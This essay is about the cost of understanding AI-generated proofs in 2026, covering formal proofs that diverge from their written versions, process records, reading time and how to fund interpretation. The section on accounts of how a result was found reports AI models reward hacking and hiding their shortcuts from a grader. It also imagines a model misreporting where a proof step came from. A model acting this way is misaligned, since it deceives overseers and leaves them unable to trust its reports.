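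In a follow-up published in July 2026, the researchers gave two of the models either a full proof or only its starting facts. Human judges preferred the messages based on full proofs in 82.5% of the drone cases, but in only 17.5% of the biology cases, where they preferred the messages based on starting facts 45% of the time. For one drone, the starting facts led to a warning about a rock "at position x9y13", while the proof led to a warning that the drone might crash into a rock ahead. For one cell line, the proof led to a vague phrase about "cancer models", while the starting facts led to the cancer's name. The steps of the proof had replaced specific terms with general ones, and whether that helps depends on what the reader needs.

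All of these models are much weaker than the ones that proved theorems in 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to the accuracy of a current system's account, or to how far anyone can rely on a text like Rubinstein's AI-assisted guide to the Riemann proof. The proofs were also tiny. A person can compare a summary with a 20-step proof in a few minutes, but nobody can do the same for a proof of 17 million lines.

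### A certificate for a different proof

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes release seems to avoid this problem, because it came with a written proof and a Lean proof. *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* is also written to be legible, and begins with about four pages on what the fluid does physically and an 18-page outline of the argument. A reader might assume that Lean had checked the argument in the paper.

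It hadn't. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared parts of the two proofs and found that they don't correspond. They explain how this can happen with a small theorem, which says that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave a chatbot running GPT-6 Astra this false proof and asked it to write the argument in Lean:

*The expression factors as (x − 1)(x + 1)². Both factors are non-negative, so the product is too.*

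The factorisation is wrong. At *x* = 0 it gives −1, but the expression equals 1. The square belongs on the other factor, and the right answer is (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). The chatbot found the right factorisation and returned a correct Lean proof, which could look like this:

```
theorem p_nonneg (x : ℝ) (h : -1 ≤ x) :
    0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 := by
  have h1 : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1)^2 * (x + 1) := by ring
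  rw [h1]
  exact mul_nonneg (sq_nonneg _) (by linarith)
```

Lean accepts this, and the theorem is true. Someone who saw only that the code compiled could easily conclude that the written proof was also right.

This happens because the system's test for success is whether Lean accepts its proof. The system has a faithful Lean version of the theorem and a written proof to use as a guide. It drafts a Lean proof, runs Lean, and revises the draft until Lean accepts it. Nothing in this loop compares the draft with the written proof. If the written proof contains a mistake, the system has to depart from that proof before the loop can end.

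Bastounis and colleagues describe in detail two mismatches between the written Navier–Stokes proof and its Lean version. One is in a lemma about a smooth function *F* on a torus (the surface of a doughnut). The lemma limits how rough the function whose derivative in a certain direction is *F* can be. In the written version, controlling *m* derivatives of that function requires controlling *m* + 4 derivatives of *F*. The closest Lean theorem requires *m* + 5, so it is weaker.

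On this point the written version looks right. You can break *F* up into waves, with one frequency *k* for each pair of whole numbers. Undoing the derivative can multiply a wave by about |*k*|, and the four extra derivatives divide it by about |*k*|⁴, so each wave contributes at most about 1/|*k*|³. The number of waves with |*k*| near *r* grows in proportion to *r*, so their sum behaves like the sum of 1/*r*² over all *r*, which is finite. The Lean proof uses a cruder estimate that requires one more derivative.

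The other mismatch is more fundamental and occurs in a step showing that two solutions must be identical. Both proofs limit the effect of a pressure term, but the limits differ and are hard to compare. The written proof uses a published theorem about an operation called the Riesz transform, whereas the Lean proof uses an easier fact about the same operation and then needs the gradient of the velocity as well. A mathematician who read the paper to learn why the Lean proof works would find an argument that the Lean proof doesn't use.

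Bastounis and colleagues say explicitly that they aren't claiming the written proof is wrong. How much the mismatch matters depends on what a reader wants from the paper. Someone who only wants to know whether the equations can break down can ignore it, because the Lean proof settles that. Someone who wants the general idea may not care either, since a correct written proof is worth reading even if Lean checked a different one. But a mathematician who uses the four-derivative lemma in her own work is relying on a claim that Lean never checked, in a paper that appears to have been checked. In September, when *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) described the result, independent mathematicians had not finished reviewing the 166-page paper.

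OpenAI carefully describes the code as formalizations of "the results presented in" the paper, which doesn't imply that the formal proofs match the written ones. Few readers would notice the difference, and one extra sentence could have made it clear. *Quantitative global regularity for Navier–Stokes equations with odd viscosity* (2026), a November paper on a related problem, includes such a sentence, warning that the formal proof does not check the written one but "follows [its parts] at some steps and differs from them at others".

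A company could also discard the original write-up and have a model translate the finished Lean proof back into English. Bastounis and colleagues object that someone would then have to check the new translation. They are right, but this would still be an improvement, because the text would at least be an attempt to describe the argument that Lean had checked. An author could make the comparison easier by printing the name of the matching Lean theorem next to each lemma, so that a reader who looked it up would see that Lean has a 5 where the paper has a 4.

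The same paper proves a much more pessimistic result: resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is in general harder than the halting problem, which is to predict whether any program will ever stop. No program can solve the halting problem, so no program can translate every possible text faithfully. But this result is about the worst possible texts. It doesn't show that ordinary lemmas can't be checked, and the paper suggests they can. When the researchers told GPT-6 Astra which lemma or bound worried them, it found the mismatch in a little over three minutes each time. They still had to confirm the findings by hand, which they describe as delicate and very time-consuming.

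### Accounts of how a result was found

Mathematicians also want to know how a system found its result, but the system's own account of this is less trustworthy. Current models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can differ from what the model did, as a training accident at Google shows.

During training, a model sometimes finds a way to earn its reward without doing the task. For example, a model asked to write a program might look up the test questions and store the answers. Developers call this reward hacking, and they penalise it when they catch it. Google accidentally applied such a penalty to a model's written reasoning too, so the model could lose reward for mentioning a shortcut as well as for taking one.

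Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) estimates the effect of letting a grader see a model's reasoning, using a small training run that was not part of any released model. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the reasoning was hidden from the grader, mentions stayed about as common as before, which suggests that the grader's penalty led the model to mention its shortcuts less often.

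If the signs of hacking are a fair measure of how many shortcuts the model took, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number it took silently rose from about 11 to about 46. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have thought it was becoming more honest.

Anthropic has accidentally trained against its models' chain of thought (CoT) more than once. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, this could lead people to believe that a model's bad behaviour was unintentional when it wasn't.

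None of this casts doubt on a formal proof, because Lean checks the steps whether or not the model accurately described how it found them.

The only evidence for a process record may be the model's own account. Suppose a model reports that it found the key step by working through small cases, when in fact it adapted the step from a preprint in its files. The report would be legible and the proof correct, but the preprint's author would get no credit. In the quarrel over Navier–Stokes, people wanted to know whose ideas had reached OpenAI's agents, and the agents' own account would be weak evidence about that. The rough timeline in Alpöge's note on the Riemann hypothesis has the same weakness, because Claude compiled it.

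Google's run involved reward hacking, not mathematical research, and it doesn't show that the systems behind the 2026 proofs gave false accounts of their work. But it is a good reason to base a process record on what the surrounding software logs automatically, such as prompts, the files each agent opened, messages between agents and dates. A company can add the model's own account, clearly labelled as such.

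In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues distinguished between producing a legible solution, which a reader can check whatever reasoning led to it, and describing that reasoning. Training for legibility therefore won't make a model's account of its own work more accurate, and might make it worse if the training rewards text that sounds convincing.

### When every proof is long

Some theorems have no explanation that is both readable and faithful, at least if the explanation has to include a complete proof. Logicians have a short argument for this.

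1. Suppose there were a formula that took the length of any provable statement and gave a limit on the length of its shortest proof.
2. A computer could then find out whether a statement was provable. It would try every possible text up to the limit and check whether any of them was a proof.
3. In 1936, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that no program can do this for every statement.
4. So there is no such formula. Whatever limit you propose, even a million pages for each letter of the statement, some theorem has only longer proofs.

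The argument doesn't show that any particular famous theorem is of this kind. The Riemann hypothesis may well not be one, since its proof became so much shorter in five days. Mathematicians more often meet theorems for which nobody has *found* a short proof, and they have been arguing about those for decades.

Tanswell and Berg review that argument in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*. Some philosophers wanted every proof to be *surveyable*, meaning that a person can grasp and verify it as a whole. The computer proof of the four-colour theorem fails this test, but so does the human proof of the classification of finite simple groups. Mathematicians accept the latter even though the people who worked on it believe it contains many small errors. They trust that experts could fix the errors without new mathematics. Tanswell and Berg also wonder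 whether people give up too easily. They point out that the four-colour proof involves 1,482 configurations, supposedly too many for anyone to check, while the mobile game Candy Crush Saga has 17,495 levels.

A long proof can have a short plan. The proof of the four-colour theorem shows that every map contains at least one of a finite list of configurations, and that a map containing any of them can be coloured with four colours if all smaller maps can. There can then be no smallest map that needs a fifth colour, and so no such map at all. A reader can understand this plan and see what the computer had to check without going through the cases.

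Other long proofs have less of a plan. One of Tanswell and Berg's examples is the proof that a Sudoku puzzle needs at least 17 clues to have only one solution. It is easy to show that it needs at least eight. If the clues contain no 8s and no 9s, you can swap all the 8s with all the 9s in any solution to get another. The clues of a puzzle with only one solution must therefore include at least eight of the nine digits.

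A computer raised the lower bound from eight clues to 17 by searching all the 16-clue possibilities and finding none with a single solution. Puzzles with 17 clues and a single solution do exist. An AI system trained to satisfy readers might well invent a neat reason for the number 17. An honest explanation would give the argument for eight, describe the search and how the programmers knew that it had missed nothing, and state that the search doesn't show why the answer is 17 rather than 16 or 18.

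## What it costs to interpret a result

An explanation that is both readable and faithful takes time to write and to read. Olah and Carter (2017), in *Research Debt*, call this effort *interpretive labour*. An author can do most of it by polishing the explanation until it is easy to follow, or do the minimum and leave readers to struggle.

A field builds up *research debt* when nobody does this work. The name comes from "technical debt", programmers' term for the extra work they create for later by writing software quickly. Olah and Carter accept that new ideas are usually rough, but they object that researchers publish the rough version and move on, so every newcomer has to struggle through it again.

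One explanation can have many readers, so small improvements add up. Olah wrote that over 100,000 people read his average blog post, and that saving each of them one second would save about 30 hours in total. But Olah and Carter think that refining an idea can take as much effort and understanding as discovering it, so a field can't hand the job to people who don't know the subject. They think researchers don't do more of this work mainly because it isn't worth their while to stop pursuing results, and they doubt that most good researchers want their work to look difficult.

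Olah and others started an online journal, Distill, to reward this kind of work in machine learning. Topos Institute's *Distilling Research at Scale* (2025) describes machine learning as a field that was producing new methods quickly but had no authoritative sources to explain them. Distill stopped publishing in 2021, when its volunteer editors were burnt out.

### Writing hours and reading hours

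Suppose the producer of a result spends *w* hours explaining it, and *N* people want to understand it. Each of them needs *r*(*w*) hours, and the more the producer explains, the fewer hours they need. The total cost in hours is

*w* + *N* · *r*(*w*)

Olah and Carter write the total effort as *a* + *bN*, where *a* is the effort of explaining, *b* is the effort each reader makes, and *N* is the number of readers.

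Suppose a proof takes each reader 50 hours to understand without an explanation, and at least 10 hours however good the explanation is. One formula that fits is *r*(*w*) = 10 + 400/(*w* + 10). The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how work on the explanation trades off against reading time.

| Hours spent explaining | Hours each reader needs | Total with 1 reader | Total with 100 readers |
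|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 5,000 |
| 10 | 30 | 40 | 3,010 |
| 30 | 20 | 50 | 2,030 |
| 70 | 15 | 85 | 1,570 |
| 190 | 12 | 202 | 1,390 |
| 390 | 11 | 401 | 1,490 |

A producer who counts only her own hours will spend none of them explaining her result. With 100 readers, the best choice is 190 hours, because at that point one more hour of explaining saves the readers exactly one hour in total. Choosing zero instead saves her 190 hours, but the readers spend 3,800 more. Even her first ten hours of explaining would save them 2,000. With 10,000 readers, the same formula would justify 1,990 hours, about a year's work, which is roughly what people put into a textbook.

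Time spent on an explanation is wasted if nobody reads it. Many of the more than 700 papers that OpenAI released in October may never have a reader outside a small specialty. At 190 hours each, explaining every paper would have taken more than 135,000 hours, or a year's work for nearly 70 people. For a paper with a one in 20 chance of getting a single reader, the expected total is 190.6 hours with the full explanation and 2.5 hours without one.

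Nobody knows *N* on the day a paper is released, but most of the explaining can wait. Spending ten hours explaining each of OpenAI's papers would take a little over 7,000 hours in total, and would cut a lone reader's time on a paper from 50 hours to 30. Someone could later write a longer explanation of any paper that turned out to be popular.

The total time depends little on who writes the explanation. Suppose the producer explains nothing, one reader works through the proof in 50 hours and spends another 190 writing it up, and the other 99 readers then need 12 hours each. The total is 1,428 hours, only 38 more than if the producer had written the explanation. The total is much higher if nobody writes the proof up and all 100 readers work through it separately.

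Human authors have that 38-hour advantage because they already understand their own proofs. If nobody at an AI company has understood its system's proof, the company's mathematicians have to begin with the same 50 hours as anyone else.

The model is seriously flawed because it counts readers who give up as time saved. Suppose that understanding the proof is worth 40 hours of work to each of the 100 people. Without an explanation it would take each of them 50 hours, so none of them starts and the model counts zero hours. If someone spent 190 hours explaining the proof, each person could understand it in 12 hours, and the readers would gain 2,800 hours between them. So a company shouldn't conclude from a lack of readers that nobody wanted to read its papers.

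It also counts reading time only as a burden, and some mathematicians would disagree. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow repeats a remark by his colleague Noam Nisan that a badly written proof leads to better understanding, because the reader has to work out the details. Fortnow replies "Perhaps", and his own experience was mixed. He says deciphering early versions of some theorems did force him to understand them well. But as a new graduate student in 1985, he spent many hours on a handwritten manuscript by Johan Håstad and felt that he had checked every step. When he began to present it, his adviser stopped him and asked for the intuition instead. "I had nothing," Fortnow writes. He only really understood the result years later, when he and Sophie Laplante wrote a different proof of it.

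### Three proofs that exhausted their readers

Long before language models, readers of a few proofs had to do most of the work themselves. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced a proof of the four-colour theorem that had taken more than a thousand hours of computer time. Three years later, the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that mathematicians had accepted a theorem whose full proof none of them had seen. He imagined Martians whose greatest mathematician, Simon, publishes many proofs and then begins to justify new results with "Simon says", which the other Martians accept as an argument. Tymoczko thought that an appeal to a computer had the same form, although people had better reasons to trust computers. He also thought that such appeals brought something like experiment into mathematics.

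The part of the proof that people could read was also hard to work through. In the early 1980s, a student named Ulrich Schmidt checked about 40% of one long case analysis for his thesis and found an error, which Appel and Haken repaired. In the 1990s, Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to read the proof, soon gave up and decided it would be more worthwhile to find their own. Theirs had 633 configurations, fewer than half as many as the original, but still needed a computer. Georges Gonthier used it as the basis for a formal proof, which he finished in 2005, almost 30 years after Appel and Haken announced theirs.

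In 1998, Thomas Hales completed a proof of the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres, with the help of his student Samuel Ferguson. It consisted of about 300 pages and a large body of computer code and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* assigned 12 referees. After about four years, they reported that they were 99% certain of the proof but could not certify the computer calculations and had no energy left to continue. The journal published a version in 2005 anyway.

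Hales wasn't satisfied with 99%, and led the project to produce a formal proof, which he and his collaborators finished in 2014. The producers put 20 years of labour into it, which spared later readers almost all the work of checking the proof but helped them much less with understanding it. To prepare for the formal version, though, Hales reorganised and simplified the argument and published it as a book in 2012, so the work on this certificate also produced some exposition.

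Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the *abc* conjecture may be the result that has taken the most effort to interpret. The conjecture is about whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* that have no common factor and satisfy *a* + *b* = *c*. In 5 + 27 = 32, the only primes that divide any of the three numbers are 2, 3 and 5. Their product is 30, and *c* is slightly bigger. Roughly, the conjecture is that *c* is rarely much bigger than the product of these primes.

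In 2012 Mochizuki, a respected number theorist at Kyoto University, posted four papers totalling more than 500 pages. They relied on a theory he had developed largely alone, and on earlier papers that few people had read. He declined invitations to lecture on the theory abroad. Other mathematicians organised workshops, but many who attended understood little more afterwards. In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent a week in Kyoto discussing the proof with him, and concluded that it had a serious gap at a step called Corollary 3.12. Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood his theory. A Kyoto journal published the papers in 2021. Mochizuki was its chief editor but took no part in the decision. Most number theorists elsewhere were still unconvinced.

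Readers of the first two proofs at least ended up with a theorem, but some of Mochizuki's readers spent months on his papers without learning whether the conjecture was true. In 2025 Mochizuki took up the idea of translating the theory into Lean. A complete translation would settle the argument, since Lean's kernel checks proofs mechanically and nobody could dismiss its result as a misunderstanding of the theory. But someone who knows the theory well has to put the disputed step into a form that Lean can check, and very few people know it that well.

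A certificate protects readers from this kind of loss. A number theorist may need a long time to work through Rubinstein's guide to the Riemann proof, but she knows from the start that the theorem is true.

### Two hundred dollars a result

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced results on ten open problems. According to Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence*, they included new limits on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space, a long-sought example of a kind of group, and a disproof of a conjecture by Alain Connes. *Mathematicians need to act*, an essay by a mathematician who works on percolation, reports that the ten results together cost roughly $2,000 in tokens at OpenAI's rates for its Sol model.

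That is about $200 per result. It presumably excludes the salaries of the staff who chose the problems and looked over the answers, and certainly excludes the cost of developing the model. Still, if a researcher's time costs $50 an hour, $200 pays for only four hours, and few people could learn the proof of a famous conjecture in that time. Reading a result like this can easily cost more than finding it, even if only one person reads it.

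The essay also estimates the cost of a result its author is working on. She has a strategy for the proof and thinks that another mathematician, given that strategy, would need three to six months to write it up, in about 70 pages. She thinks a leading AI model could do the same for about $200. These figures are estimates, but $200 is also the average price of the August results.

The most detailed account of reading an AI proof is in *Even more on AI and math*, a blog post by a computer scientist. In 2015 he publicly posed two problems he had been unable to solve. This year his colleague Ryan O'Donnell, who doesn't work in that area, gave one of them to ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, with a hint to first try proving the problem computationally hard. It found a proof on the first attempt, after nearly an hour.

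The proof was more than seven pages long. He describes it as well written on the surface, but it gave little intuition and introduced more notation than he could keep in his head. He and O'Donnell asked the AI to look for mistakes and test many examples, and it found nothing wrong. He still wasn't satisfied, and decided that proving the theorem himself would be easier than understanding the machine's proof. Robertson and his colleagues had come to the same conclusion about Appel and Haken's proof of the four-color theorem.

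He succeeded with a two-page proof of his own that shows something slightly stronger. He credits the AI with telling him which answer to aim for, giving him a reason to try, and criticising his drafts. But the work took him "quite a while", and he fell behind on other work.

This is one person's experience with one proof, and he admits that people find their own proofs easier to remember than anyone else's. He also doesn't say how many hours he spent. But he was about as well prepared as a reader can be, having posed the problem and spent years proving related results, and he still could not master seven pages of proof.

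The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had more trouble with a longer paper, one of OpenAI's October papers, which proves the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems it is hard to approximate the answer even slightly better than a standard method does. Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for much of her career. In *The Mathocalypse*, her husband, Aaronson (2026), quotes the texts she sent him on the evening of the release. She told him the paper was so badly written that "it's impossible to read it without AI help". It mentioned earlier work without saying why that work applied, and many of its citations were irrelevant.

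When she asked OpenAI's Astra what one component of the proof was supposed to achieve, it assembled an answer from statements scattered throughout the paper. An editor could have put those statements in one place before the release, so that each reader didn't have to ask. She was giving her first impressions after a few hours, though, and may have found the paper easier later.

Fortnow thinks some complaints about OpenAI's October papers are unfair, because first versions of human proofs were often bad too. He gave up on fully understanding several celebrated ones, even after hearing their authors give talks. He adds that a stuck reader can now ask an AI, whereas he used to ask the author only as a last resort. He also finds that Claude writes up proofs better than OpenAI's model does.

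### Simpler proofs within two days

Interpretation is getting cheaper as well, and the best evidence comes from the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The 3-SAT problem is to determine whether a set of switches can be arranged to meet every condition on a list. Each condition names a position for three of the switches and is met if at least one of them is in its named position. The hypothesis was that, in the worst case, the time any method needs to solve this problem grows exponentially with the number of switches.

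If the hypothesis were true, there would be a fixed number *c* above zero such that solving a problem with *n* switches always takes at least about 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case. Trying every setting takes about 2^*n* steps. OpenAI's algorithm, announced on 26 October, has an exponent proportional to *n* log log *n*/√(log *n*). That exponent grows only slightly more slowly than *n*, but it eventually falls below *cn* however small *c* is, so the hypothesis is false.

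Anthropic released its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), soon afterwards. According to the short process record released with it, an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. The page where they posted it labels the text as mainly AI-generated and lists the level of human understanding as "some parts". The company had spent at most ten or eleven days on the explanation, and it was honest about how far it had got.

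By 28 October, Ryan O'Donnell, the colleague who had prompted ChatGPT so successfully, and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs, Fortnow reports in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). He praises both for aiming at simplicity instead of the fastest possible algorithm. Anyone who only wants to refute the hypothesis can use a slower algorithm, as long as its exponent still falls below every *cn*, and can leave out whatever OpenAI's authors needed to make theirs faster. Fortnow recommends O'Donnell's paper as the starting point for readers who want to understand the proof. He doesn't mention what tools either of them used.

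A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an 18-page proof that they describe as elementary and self-contained. In a statement reproduced in Cook (2026), *An elementary refutation of ETH*, they do say that they used ChatGPT (Astra) extensively to learn about the problem, try out constructions, turn sketches into proofs and help with the writing. They say the main ideas behind the constructions are their own.

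Other people worked out what the result meant in practice. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) cites two notes from the same week on when the new algorithms start to beat trying every setting. Judging by the title of Stefan Szeider's note, dated 27 October, OpenAI's algorithm is no improvement until a problem has about 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ switches, a number with nearly 40,000 digits. It took a day for someone to tell people who solve 3-SAT problems for a living that they will never meet one that large.

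Theorists had more work to do, because they had used the hypothesis to show that hundreds or perhaps thousands of other problems were hard. *WIRED* ran a headline that called decades of research "irrelevant". *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that most of these results need only a small change. It goes back to an older assumption, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. The new algorithms don't contradict this assumption, which in its simplest form says that no algorithm for 3-SAT has an exponent as low as *n*^0.99, or *n* to any other fixed power below 1.

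One example is the problem of finding a round trip that visits every point exactly once in a network whose lines don't cross. Researchers already knew how to turn a 3-SAT problem of size *s* into such a network with *n* points, where *n* is about *s*². If the network problem could be solved in a running time with an exponent of *n*^0.4, then 3-SAT could be solved with an exponent of about *s*^0.8, which the 1990 assumption rules out. The same argument works for any power of *n* below a half. The old hypothesis ruled out every exponent that grows more slowly than √*n*, so theorists lose very little by using the 1990 assumption instead.

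Brunner and colleagues prove this once for any such translation, then list the old and new results for well over a dozen problems. To update most other results, a theorist only has to look up how much larger the translation makes the problem. Here *N* is large, and one team's hours save a great many people from doing the same work. Brunner and colleagues note that the method can't recover some of the finest distinctions, which depended on logarithmic factors in the exponent.

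The refutation was probably unusually easy to interpret. Both companies had released papers in prose, whereas readers of the Riemann proof had to start from code. The result was famous, and every computer scientist learns its central problem as a student, so many qualified people wanted to simplify it. OpenAI also arranged for Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis, and Ryan Williams to study the proof. A minor result in a small field would have none of these advantages.

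### Cheaper writing and the same readers

Suppose AI cuts the time needed to produce an explanation to a tenth, so that one that used to take 190 hours now takes 19. In the earlier example with 100 readers, it would then be worth producing an explanation that once took about 620 hours and now takes 62. Each reader would still need 10.6 hours. The total would fall by only a fifth, from 1,390 hours to about 1,125, and nearly all of the remaining time would be spent reading.

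This example assumes that nobody can learn the proof in under ten hours. AI help of the kind Moshkovitz, Mazor and Pass describe could reduce that minimum, and the total would fall much further. But no one seems to have measured how much time such help saves. Somebody would also have to check that the AI's explanations described the right proofs.

The number of results is growing faster than the number of readers, and maintainers of shared software have the same difficulty with AI-written code. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote about an AI's proof of a conjecture he had posed with Andris Ambainis in 2009. He wrote the post because the conjecture had his name on it, but said that open problems were being solved so quickly that he couldn't write about each one. *Even more on AI and math* mentions that another researcher, Dominik Peters,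 has a collection of AI-generated proofs that he hasn't had time to write up. Its author suggests that universities may need more mathematicians just to keep up with AI, though he doesn't expect them to hire nearly enough.

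## Who should pay for interpretation

If mathematicians are to keep up with AI results, someone has to pay for more reading time or for explanations that make the reading quicker. The payer could be the company that produced the result, the people who want to understand it, or a public or charitable funder. The cost might also fall to almost nothing if readers' own AI systems can explain any result on request.

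People who disagree about who should pay are often applying different principles. Suppose soot from a factory's chimney dirties the sheets that the laundry next door hangs out to dry. You could say that the factory should pay because it causes the damage, or that the laundry's customers should pay because they benefit from clean sheets. You could also ask who can solve the problem most cheaply. If a $500 dryer would work as well as a $50,000 filter on the chimney, fitting the filter would be wasteful, whoever is to blame. The factory could still pay for the laundry's dryer, so whoever solves the problem doesn't have to be the one who pays.

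### The case for charging the producer

Economists call pollution such as soot a negative externality, a harm to people who had no say in the decision that caused it. AGMAI, the advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study, uses the same term for the harm that AI companies do to mathematicians when they release results as marketing.

The comparison with soot works better when people can't avoid dealing with an unexplained proof. A mathematician with no interest in the proof can leave it unread, but a doctoral student who has spent two years on the problem has to find out whether the new paper solves it and how much of her own work is still useful. If nobody has verified the paper, she may have to check it as well. The producer is therefore more clearly responsible for the extra work caused by an unverified or confusing paper than for the effort people choose to put into learning a correct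 proof.

The producer can also do some of the work with the least effort, because it has the logs and the model, and an hour spent tidying a paper before release can save time for every reader. But it is no better placed than others to understand a proof that is new to its own staff, and the leading experts on the subject probably work somewhere else. In a sensible version of this answer, the producer would tidy the paper and pay other people to understand it, which is roughly what AGMAI recommended in September.

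### The Advisory Group's recommendations

AGMAI exists because OpenAI asked for advice after the Fields medallists' declaration. According to the group's home page, *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the company approached several mathematicians about an external advisory board. With OpenAI's agreement, they set up an independent group instead and invited others to join. The nine members include Timothy Gowers, Ravi Vakil and the physicist Edward Witten. They accept no payment for this work and have no power over any company's decisions.

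In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026), another Fields medallist, adds that members have signed nothing to limit what they say in public, apart from the obvious confidentiality requirements. He admits that nine people cannot be a representative sample of mathematicians, and he expects AI companies to spin whatever the group says. He joined anyway, partly because mathematicians who refused to say how a company could do better would be in a weak position to complain. In the comments, Jerome Buzzi doubted that the companies needed advice, since they could easily have hired academic mathematicians to help them meet academic standards. That is a fair point about citations and clear writing, which companies could handle without a committee, but academic standards don't cover who should pay when nobody understands a paper, because the question had hardly come up before.

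OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* announced on 21 September that a model the company had begun training on 28 August had solved more than 100 long-standing open problems. OpenAI had not yet published the solutions. The advisory group (AGMAI) asked mathematicians what a responsible release would look like, received more than 600 replies, and published its recommendations on 29 September, eight days after the announcement. AGMAI reports that a "clear plurality" of respondents supported the recommendations. A plurality can be less than half, and the people who replied within a week may have had stronger views than most.

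The first recommendation is that companies stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that outsiders can't use. The others are for companies that continue to do so. These companies should release significant results responsibly and as soon as possible. If nobody understands a result, the company must take responsibility for ensuring that people eventually do. It must provide significant funding for this work but not direct it, because the work should remain "organic and community led".

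These demands are hard to meet together, since a company can't guarantee that mathematicians will understand a proof if it has no say in what they do. The most reasonable reading is that the company owes them money and materials but can't be held responsible for whether they understand the proof.

Ordinary academic rules apply to a paper that some responsible mathematician fully understands, and the special rules apply to papers that nobody understands, but many results fall in between. Anthropic listed human understanding of its 3-SAT paper as "some parts", and Alpöge understood some of his Riemann proof when he released it. Still, the division gives companies a reasonable incentive, because they can't avoid the cost of interpretation by leaving everyone ignorant. A company can pay its own mathematicians to learn a proof properly and give talks about it, or it can pay outsiders to learn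 it.

For papers that nobody understands, the advice separates what a company should do on release from the support it should give afterwards. The initial duties include a literature search, a readable paper and a process record. AGMAI accepts that current models may not write or cite as well as a good mathematician, but says a company should still do its best.

Afterwards, existing nonprofit institutions should hand out the company's money, because they already have procedures for awarding grants. The amount should depend on how important and complex the results are. 新智元's *1500万美元！OpenAI联手Anthropic，请数学家给AI“验卷”* (2026), a Chinese report, lists long-term study groups and summer schools on complicated proofs among the group's suggestions. Capucci (2026), who summarized the advice on Mastodon, notes that the group also thought companies would help mathematics more by giving all mathematicians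 fair access to their best models.

### What OpenAI did a week later

On 6 October, OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts, which it grouped into 372 families of related results. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI wrote that it had consulted AGMAI and drawn on its recommendations, but it followed some much more closely than others.

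| What AGMAI asked for | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use | Continued, and called it important to keep doing so |
| Search the literature and cite whoever had each idea first | Promised to improve citations in future releases |
| Have a model write a conventional paper with a friendly introduction | Released manuscripts, and promised better exposition in future |
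| Use a repository that no AI company controls, with permanent identifiers and a record of changes | Used its own GitHub repository, with a public revision history |
| For each result, give the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time and the cost | Described an unnamed internal model, estimated the computing used, and published ten summaries of its reasoning |
| Formalize proofs as far as possible and state which ones lack a formal version | Supplied Lean material for about 42% of the main results, by 新智元's count, and warned that the others might contain errors |
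| Explain how it chose the problems and how many comparable ones the model failed to solve | Published statistics on the problems attempted, about 4,000 in all |
| Pay for work on understanding, through existing nonprofits | Pledged $5 million through the Simons Foundation nine days later |

The statistics on attempts improve on a list of successes because they show that the model produced roughly one family of results for every 11 problems it tried. The summaries of its reasoning are much less adequate, since there are only ten and they can cover fewer than 3% of the families. OpenAI evidently knew that its repository also fell short, because it said it was still looking for a community-hosted alternative that would meet the group's guidelines.

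The papers' quality is harder to judge from outside. Dana Moshkovitz's complaints about irrelevant citations and missing explanations concern a single paper, but it settled one of the most important problems in her field. If OpenAI's most prominent papers have these flaws, it seems unlikely that anyone spent much time on the obscure ones.

The release also left some of the checking to readers. On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised 14 others. In one of the three, the proof used +1 for a quantity that should have been −1 under the paper's own convention. With the correct sign, a count that was supposed to be zero no longer was, so the proof could not use a theorem it depended on. The other two manuscripts used the same construction, and one of them concerned a case of the Hodge conjecture. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing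 AI Research* (2026), 719 manuscripts remain.

OpenAI withdrew only three of the 722 papers, all within a day, but a reader on 6 October couldn't have known which three to avoid. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, suggested that OpenAI should first release the papers that Lean had verified, then post the others separately and ask for help in checking them. This would have taken OpenAI almost no extra work, and readers could have seen straight away whether a proof had been verified or still needed checking.

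OpenAI defends the exercise by saying that it has to test its unreleased models on mathematics and other sciences to build better tools for those subjects. It says it wants to give scientists these tools directly and is working towards releasing the model responsibly. That is a reason to run the tests, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI had to publish the results before they were easier to read. AGMAI's advice is a partial excuse, because AGMAI asked for release as soon as possible.

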